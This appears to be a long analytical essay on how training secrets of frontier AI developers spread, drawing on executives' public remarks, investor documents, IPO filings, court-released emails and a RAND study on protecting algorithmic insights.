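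In September 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions online for about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI safety. Nobody recorded the session, but one participant posted notes. These were removed at Altman's request because he had wanted the exchange to stay more off the record, but The Decoder summarised them in *OpenAI*.

According to the notes, Altman expected GPT-4 to be a text-only model, probably not much larger than GPT-3 but trained with far more computation. He expected most of the improvement to come from better data and algorithms and more careful fine-tuning. Other participants remembered him predicting that people would start comparing models by training computation instead of parameter count.

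Altman's description did not fit the Kaplan rule, which puts most of any extra computation into a larger model. A competitor who believed him could work out what had changed from the formula C = 6ND. If the computation C grows a great deal while the number of parameters N hardly grows, the number of training tokens D must grow almost as much as C.

One reader of the notes reached a similar conclusion, that OpenAI would train a model of about GPT-3's size for much longer. The reader argued that GPT-3's training had not covered its whole text collection even once, that some enormous models with too little training had disappointed, and that models much larger than GPT-3 are hard to serve to users. A participant objected that, as far as they could remember, Altman had not said this, and asked the reader to mark it as a deduction. The reader could no longer remember whether Altman had said it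 or they had inferred it, and edited the comment.

The deduction was a good one. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, OpenAI trained it on 43 times as many tokens as GPT-3, with only 1.6 times as many parameters working on each token. The notes were less reliable on other points:

| Altman's forecast, according to the notes | GPT-4 as released or leaked |
|---|---|
| Text only | Also accepts images |
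| Not much larger than GPT-3 | 1.6 times the parameters per token, but about 10 times in total |
| Much more computation | About 68 times as much |
| Able to take in longer passages | 8,192 tokens at launch, against GPT-3's 2,048 |

Altman and the note-taker may both have been right at the time, since plans can change in eighteen months. But people who attended the session complained that the notes shortened long answers until the tone was gone and left out the questions, so a reader could not tell which subjects Altman had raised himself.

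DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule about six months after the session, so Altman's hint could have given a rival who acted on it at once a head start of six months at most. Nobody has shown that any rival did. Meta started its copy of GPT-3 within weeks of the session and kept to GPT-3's size and token count, and Google's PaLM, published the following April, was still trained on far too little text for its size. The copied numbers left open whether OpenAI had noticed its own mistake, but the hint indicates that it probably had by September 2021.

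Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, had already given a much less accurate forecast in August 2021. He told WIRED that he had learned from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters and was several years away. Cerebras had just unveiled a computer that it said could train models with up to 120 trillion. Altman told the session that OpenAI was not aiming for anything near 100 trillion. Feldman's figure is about 55 times the leaked total.

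A competitor could have tested the claim of 100 trillion parameters with the public Kaplan rule. A model that size is 571 times as large as GPT-3, so under the rule, whose exponent is 0.73, it needs 571^(1/0.73), or about 6,000 times the computation. Cottier put the cost of GPT-3's final run at $12 million, so the larger run would cost about $72 billion. OpenAI could not have been planning such a run, even with much cheaper chips.

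The rumour of a GPT-4 "500x larger" than its predecessor persisted anyway. In *Rumor*, a thread about it on OpenAI's community forum, one user replied that Altman's answers seemed to rule it out and linked to the notes, adding that the site appeared to be having issues. The notes, removed at Altman's request, had been some of the best evidence against the false rumour.

### A model of GPT-4's size on 8,000 chips

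Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, launched the Blackwell generation of chips in his keynote at the company's developer conference in March 2024. More than 12,000 people attended in person, according to NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024). Huang used GPT-4 to explain why customers would need the new chips. He said it had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on several trillion tokens, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). He also said that training a mixture of experts of that size would take about 90 days on 8,000 chips of the previous generation, Hopper.

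Anyone in the audience could estimate the training computation from that example:

1. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so 8,000 chips provide about 6.2 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
2. A Hopper chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in training. At that speed throughout, the run would come to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they average 35% of their top speed, the total is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

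In the spring of 2023, Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4's training took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 5 × 10^25. The close match depends on the 35% figure, which Huang did not give. Using 20% would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and using 50% would give 3.1 × 10^25, both within Epoch AI's interval.

Huang's example also cannot describe OpenAI's own run, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, before it could have had that many Hopper chips. According to the 2023 leak, OpenAI used 25,000 chips of the previous generation for 90 to 100 days. A Hopper chip is about 3.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and 25,000 divided by 3.2 is about 7,800, so Nvidia may have got its figure of 8,000 by converting the older run into Hopper chips. Nvidia could have known about that run as OpenAI's supplier, or it could have read about it in the leak. If it relied on the leak, the keynote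 added no new information about the run.

Huang also gave a total, which ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quoted as "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. He presented it as following from trillions of parameters and trillions of tokens, but the number of tokens it implies depends on how many parameters are used for each one. If all 1.8 trillion were used for every token, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for 2.8 trillion tokens, which fits "several trillion". With the 277 billion per token in the leaked design, it would be enough for 18 trillion. Huang's figures don't settle which is right, though a competitor deciding how much text to collect would want to know.

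Someone working from the press coverage could also have gone wrong by relying on ZDNET's figure for the Hopper chip's speed, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. That is double the chip's 16-bit speed and close to its 8-bit speed, so using it in step 2 doubles every total that follows.

By March 2024 the figures had been in circulation for eight months, and Mistral and DeepSeek had already published their own mixture-of-experts models, so the keynote came too late to influence those designs. It could still have misled a developer about how much compute a competitive model needs. Huang's example comes to about 17 million chip-hours, roughly six times the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported in December 2024 for training V3.

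### Anthropic's pitch deck

People raising money have to explain what they will spend it on. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a slide deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* summarised the plan, which was to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model called "Claude-Next", intended to be ten times as capable as the best existing AI. Anthropic expected training to take about 10^25 FLOP on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computation.

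TechCrunch's article wrongly described 10^25 FLOP as several orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the day had used. Google had publicly reported training PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so Anthropic was planning about four times as much. Outside estimates already put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, at about twice the figure in the deck. If those estimates were right, Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a run about half the size of one its main rival had finished. Anthropic may have written the slides before GPT-4 came out, and it may have meant 10^25 only as a rough order of magnitude, which could also describe 3 × 10^25.

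The budget and the planned computation are also hard to reconcile. At the leaked cost of GPT-4, $63 million for 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, Claude-Next's training run would have cost about $29 million. Anthropic's $1 billion budget was 34 times that, whereas Cottier estimated that the whole GPT-3 project cost about four times as much as its final run. The rest of the budget must have been for other things, such as experiments, salaries and chips for later use, or else the two numbers described different plans. A rival who saw only the budget would have expected a much larger training run than a rival who saw only the FLOP figure.

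The claim "ten times as capable" is even harder to use because capability has no unit. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and there is no agreed way to convert a lower loss into a multiple of capability.

Rivals could learn from Anthropic's investor deck how strongly the company believed in scaling. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A chief executive at another company could have shown that sentence to a hesitant board. But a company would make this claim to investors whether or not it was true, because it gives them a reason to invest now. Nobody has shown that a competitor changed its plans because of the deck.

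### What companies disclose when they go public

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States files a prospectus, called an S-1, and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. The numbers in an S-1 should therefore be more reliable than those in a pitch deck. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the filing that Anthropic had spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $1 billion a month, as much as the 2023 deck budgeted for 18 months. Anthropic named the four makers whose chips it uses but not each one's share, and it did not explain how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers. Rivals can learn the budget from the filing, but not the size of any model or the amount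 of text used to train it.

Anthropic blacked out the total of its future computing commitments in the public version of its IPO filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Outside estimates of the total ranged from at least $518 billion to as much as $807 billion, partly because they counted different contracts. The filing gives more detail about Anthropic's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interpreted the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

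One company's filing can also reveal details of another's business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed its own S-1 in May 2026. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Anthropic's competitors learned about a large part of its computing supply five months before Anthropic published its own accounts. SpaceX had also deleted from an earlier draft the cost of building its first two Colossus II clusters, $2.7 million per megawatt. The research firm PitchBook saw the draft, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* printed the figure. It was about a quarter of the usual cost, which would interest anyone building a data centre but would not help them train a model.

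### Microsoft's six months with BERT

Microsoft was OpenAI's most important investor, and the American government's antitrust case against Google has made public part of Microsoft's reasoning. The case brought to light a June 2019 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates (Fortune, 2024). According to OODA Loop's *Microsoft concern over Google's lead drove OpenAI investment* (2024), the email came out after the New York Times, Bloomberg and other media organisations pressed for more public access to the case. Most of the email's four pages are blacked out.

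The legible part of Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019) is about BERT, a language model that Google had described in a paper in October 2018. Microsoft tried to train its own copy of the largest version, which has 340 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Scott wrote that his engineers "had the template for the model" but still needed about six months to train it because "our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year in total to put the model into its products and start on larger ones.

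Scott described two delays that are usually hard to tell apart. Google had a lead of at least six months before Microsoft began, which an earlier paper could have shortened. Microsoft then took another six months after it had the recipe. A more detailed paper would not have shortened this second delay much, because Microsoft lacked the systems for training on many chips and experience using them. Scott added that even with more money, his company's small teams would "have to go through a learning process to scale up".

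Two and a half years later, Meta's engineers trained a model 500 times larger in 78 days. Much of the difference must come from public software such as Megatron-LM, which came out three months after Scott's email. Microsoft also caught up faster than Scott had feared. He thought it was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning, but in February 2020 it announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, 50 times the size of the BERT model it had struggled to copy. He was arguing for a large investment, so he had reason to make the gap look wide.

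In the email, Scott, a senior executive, also describes how he came to believe in scale. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google had been showing off systems that played games, which he had dismissed as stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He had also seen Google's products improve. Google had just gained ten percentage points on one measure of how well search engines answer questions, a gain he credited to models like BERT. The same day, Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

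Rivals could not read the email until it was almost five years old, when it was no longer useful to them. In 2019, Google could have learned from it how far ahead the company was. Amazon or Meta could have learned that a published recipe might still take half a year of work, and could have started building their training systems sooner.

### Sorting good hints from bad ones

Public statements and investor documents mostly conveyed confidence in scaling. Altman, Huang and Anthropic all told their audiences that the leading companies expected much larger training runs to be worthwhile, and later events proved them right. The figures in these sources were much less reliable. Huang's total for GPT-4 was about 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's target for its next model was about half of that estimate, and Feldman's parameter count was 55 times the leaked one.

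The speaker's position was a poor guide to which numbers to trust. Feldman had talked to OpenAI directly and gave his figure of 100 trillion parameters to a well-known magazine under his own name, while Altman's forecast was known only from a stranger's notes. A calculation from the scaling laws and the price of chips was a better guide, since it rules out a model that large and makes Altman's forecast look sensible. Companies that already trusted those laws could have done this calculation in a few minutes. Companies that did not trust them had the most to gain from a good hint, but they had no obvious reason to believe Altman's over Feldman's.

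## What insiders and security experts say about where secrets escape

Altman, Huang and Anthropic chose what to tell their audiences, but developers also lose information that they meant to keep, and much of that loss leaves no record. In 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, collected security specialists' views on how this happens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his views that year in two interviews that seem at first to contradict each other.

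### Six properties of a secret

The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer could protect the techniques and design know-how that make its AI systems better or cheaper. It covers everything from a scaling law to the code for a whole training system, but not trained models, raw data or general knowledge that is already public.

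They describe an insight by four properties that affect how easily it gets out: its size, who has access to it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can detect it. Two more affect its value to whoever obtains it: transferability, or how well it works on other models and chips, and shelf life, or how long it remains an advantage. The table applies all six to the twenty-token rule, as it stood before DeepMind published it in March 2022, and to a complete training system.

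| Property | Twenty-token rule before publication | Complete training system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | Tens of thousands of lines of code, plus what its builders remember |
| Who has access | Anyone who plans a large run, and the managers who pay for it | Many engineers, most of whom know only their own part |
| Where it is stored | Slides, messages, memory | Code, settings, logs, memory |
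| Visibility from outside | Low, unless the developer reveals the model's size and amount of text | Very low |
| Transferability | High for dense language models | Lower, because engineers build it around particular chips and software |
| Shelf life | Months, once several developers are looking for it | Code ages with each generation of chips, while the skill of running it lasts longer |

The rule leaks much more easily, because one employee can remember it and pass it on without the employer ever knowing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider large, complex insights inherently harder to steal, but they see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism. Workshop participants said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

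An insight's value also depends on who gets it. The twenty-token rule can save a developer with plenty of chips and text a large part of its budget, but it doesn't help a developer without chips.

### Twenty experts and 44 ways to lose a secret

The two-day workshop took place in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten remotely, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The study lists 44 ways a developer can lose an insight. RAND had identified 38 of them in an earlier study of how to protect trained models, and added the other six mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or letting someone see it.

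The experts judged which of these were feasible for each of five classes of adversary. The weakest is roughly one person with some security expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

Workshop participants consistently ranked human sources as the top concern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say employees accidentally give things away in casual conversations, at conference presentations and on social occasions, and call these major risks that "technical controls alone cannot address". The experts rated former employees as a risk even when the adversary was in the weakest class. That is plausible, because it takes no technical skill to learn something from a person who already knows it, and a former employee might not even realise it is a secret. Soumith Chintala, an industry insider, described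 much the same thing in 2023 when he guessed that the design of GPT-4 was being "passed around".

For these ratings, each expert answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from one to five. A high score therefore means most experts thought a loss was possible. The scores do not measure how often losses happen or how much the developer loses, and the researchers did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft.

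The choice of experts matters too. Of the 20 RAND lists, eight worked in security engineering or security leadership, three specialised in attacks that work through people, one was an AI researcher and one was an AI safety expert. Security specialists are good at imagining how information could get out, but an AI researcher is better placed to judge whether a remark at a conference dinner would change anyone's next training run. Still, the experts overwhelmingly agreed on the concern about people, including those outside the three specialists, though they disagreed about other things, such as whether a developer needs soundproof rooms.

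The study gives few real cases for the channels rated highest. Its only example involving a former employee is a 2025 American indictment that accuses an engineer of uploading his employer's technical files before he left to start a company. Like xAI's complaints about its former staff, that case involves copied files, whereas the experts worried mainly about what people remember and say. The study gives no example of an AI developer losing an insight in casual conversation. Such losses may be rare, or they may be common but go unnoticed.

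### What it would take to stop people talking

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, one for each class of adversary. Their main tool is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that each employee knows only what the job requires. The restrictions on staff tighten as the levels rise:

- At level two, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and leavers go through a set exit procedure.
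- At level three, the developer creates formal compartments, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each.
- At level four, it reviews employees' publications and social media posts and restricts their international travel.
- At level five, nobody works on secret methods from home, nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site.

The last two levels would be hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine results from different areas. For example, someone designing a model needs to know what the people preparing the text have found. Workshop participants disagreed over whether the protection was worth the burden, but neither side denied that the burden or the threat was real.

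Withholding a paper is much easier for a developer, and does it less harm, than closing off conversation. A manager can withhold a paper in an afternoon, and the developer loses some credit and perhaps some recruits. Closing off conversation means changing how everyone in the company works, and it protects little if only one of several developers with the same knowledge does it.

### A few lines of code

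In early 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic's recommendations to the new American administration included protection against industrial espionage (transcript in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said of AI developers' methods that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and asked for more help from the government.

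A few lines of code can plausibly be worth $100 million. If a developer spends $1 billion on a training run, a small code change that makes the run 10% cheaper saves that much the first time it is used.

John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, raised the remark with Amodei a few months later in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 podcast interview. Collison pointed out that drug companies have patents and that the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies manages to keep its employees. He asked how an AI company could keep a lead when its secrets were so short.

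Amodei agreed that some secrets are like that, but said that as the field matures, "it starts to be more about know-how and ability to ...". He said other developers tend to discover the simple ideas themselves, or everyone soon hears of them. Work that is hard or tedious to engineer is more collective, which in his view makes it harder to leak and "substantially more defensible". He added that secrets still leak and that Anthropic compartmentalises information and tries to keep its staff.

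Amodei's statements are compatible because a few lines of code can save $100 million this year and be common knowledge the next. At the think tank he was describing what a thief could take, and on the podcast he was describing what keeps a company ahead.

Amodei's two remarks differ in emphasis, and a few months is too short for the field to have matured much between them. The difference in audience may be a better explanation. He was asking officials for protection against spies, and the danger is easier to grasp when a secret fits in a few lines. On the podcast he was explaining why Anthropic was a good business, and a lead that rests on engineering sounds safer to investors than one that any employee could take to a rival. He may well have believed both remarks, but he had an interest in making each of them.

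He also had reason to stress loyalty. On the podcast he claimed that Anthropic had the highest retention rate of any AI company. Fortune (2025) put its rate at 80% for employees hired in the previous two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind, so about a fifth of Anthropic's recent hires had left. The figures cover all employees, and researchers may leave more or less often. Still, a difference of two percentage points would do little to protect secrets, especially those short enough for one departing employee to remember.

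### Do simple ideas spread quickly?

Reasoning models support Amodei's view that simple ideas soon spread. In the Cheeky Pint interview, he described them as language models that also learn by trial and error, and said, "There's nothing more to it than that." OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek published its own method about four months later.

The twenty-token rule is a counterexample. It is a very simple idea, yet the developers who followed GPT-3 missed it for nearly two years, probably because the Kaplan rule seemed settled and few looked for a better one. With o1, rivals could see from OpenAI's charts that there was something to find and roughly where to look. A developer that had found the twenty-token rule in 2020 and kept quiet might have had it to itself for a long time.

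However, some engineering knowledge is easy to leak. Meta's engineers steadied OPT-175B partly by changing a single threshold. Much of what a team learns from a difficult run consists of small facts like this, including which remedies failed, and any one of them is easy to pass on. In RAND's notes on the workshop, an insight is something a person could share in a 30-minute call, and it includes knowing what does not work.

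A visitor who hears ten such facts still cannot diagnose a problem those facts don't cover, just as the British physicists could not when they had only a laser's circuit diagram. A thief who copied the whole codebase would face a similar limit, because they would have to maintain it without the people who wrote it. The system as a whole is therefore harder to leak than its parts.

Even if knowledge is hard to leak, a rival can develop it independently. At CFR, Amodei said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce "the same kind of engineering innovations" as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that this worried him. By his account, DeepSeek had matched the leaders in the kind of work he would later call defensible, and it had hired few people from American laboratories.

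### What either answer would mean for the channels

If the most valuable secrets are small, they can escape through almost any channel. Withholding a paper protects a result only until somebody mentions it at a conference, changes jobs or finds it independently. Rules that delay staff moves would help less than they seem to, since a departing engineer can explain a short idea without starting a new job. To keep such secrets, a developer would have to block every channel, which would require something like the upper levels of protection in the RAND study.

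Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Amodei said at CFR that the cost falls about fourfold a year. At those rates, a rival cut off from six months of improvements would need 1.7 to 2 times as much computation to get the same result. This is an upper bound because it assumes the rival discovers nothing itself in the meantime, which is unlikely for any developer with a research team.

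If the valuable knowledge is mostly accumulated engineering, papers and leaked figures matter less. A rival could learn what to build from a list like the 2023 account of GPT-4 but would still lack the ability to build it. A single recruit would bring only part of what a team knows, particularly from a company that compartmentalizes information. Groups that leave together, as Anthropic's founders did, would matter more. Keeping staff would then protect a company better than keeping individual results secret.

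Software releases such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM would also matter more, because followers can use them without hiring anyone. A developer that wanted to slow its followers should then worry more about releasing its training code than about publishing a scaling law.

If Amodei is right that the hard part has shifted since 2020 towards large systems that take years to build, the experience of the developers who followed GPT-3 understates how much a newcomer now gains from hiring people who have built such systems.
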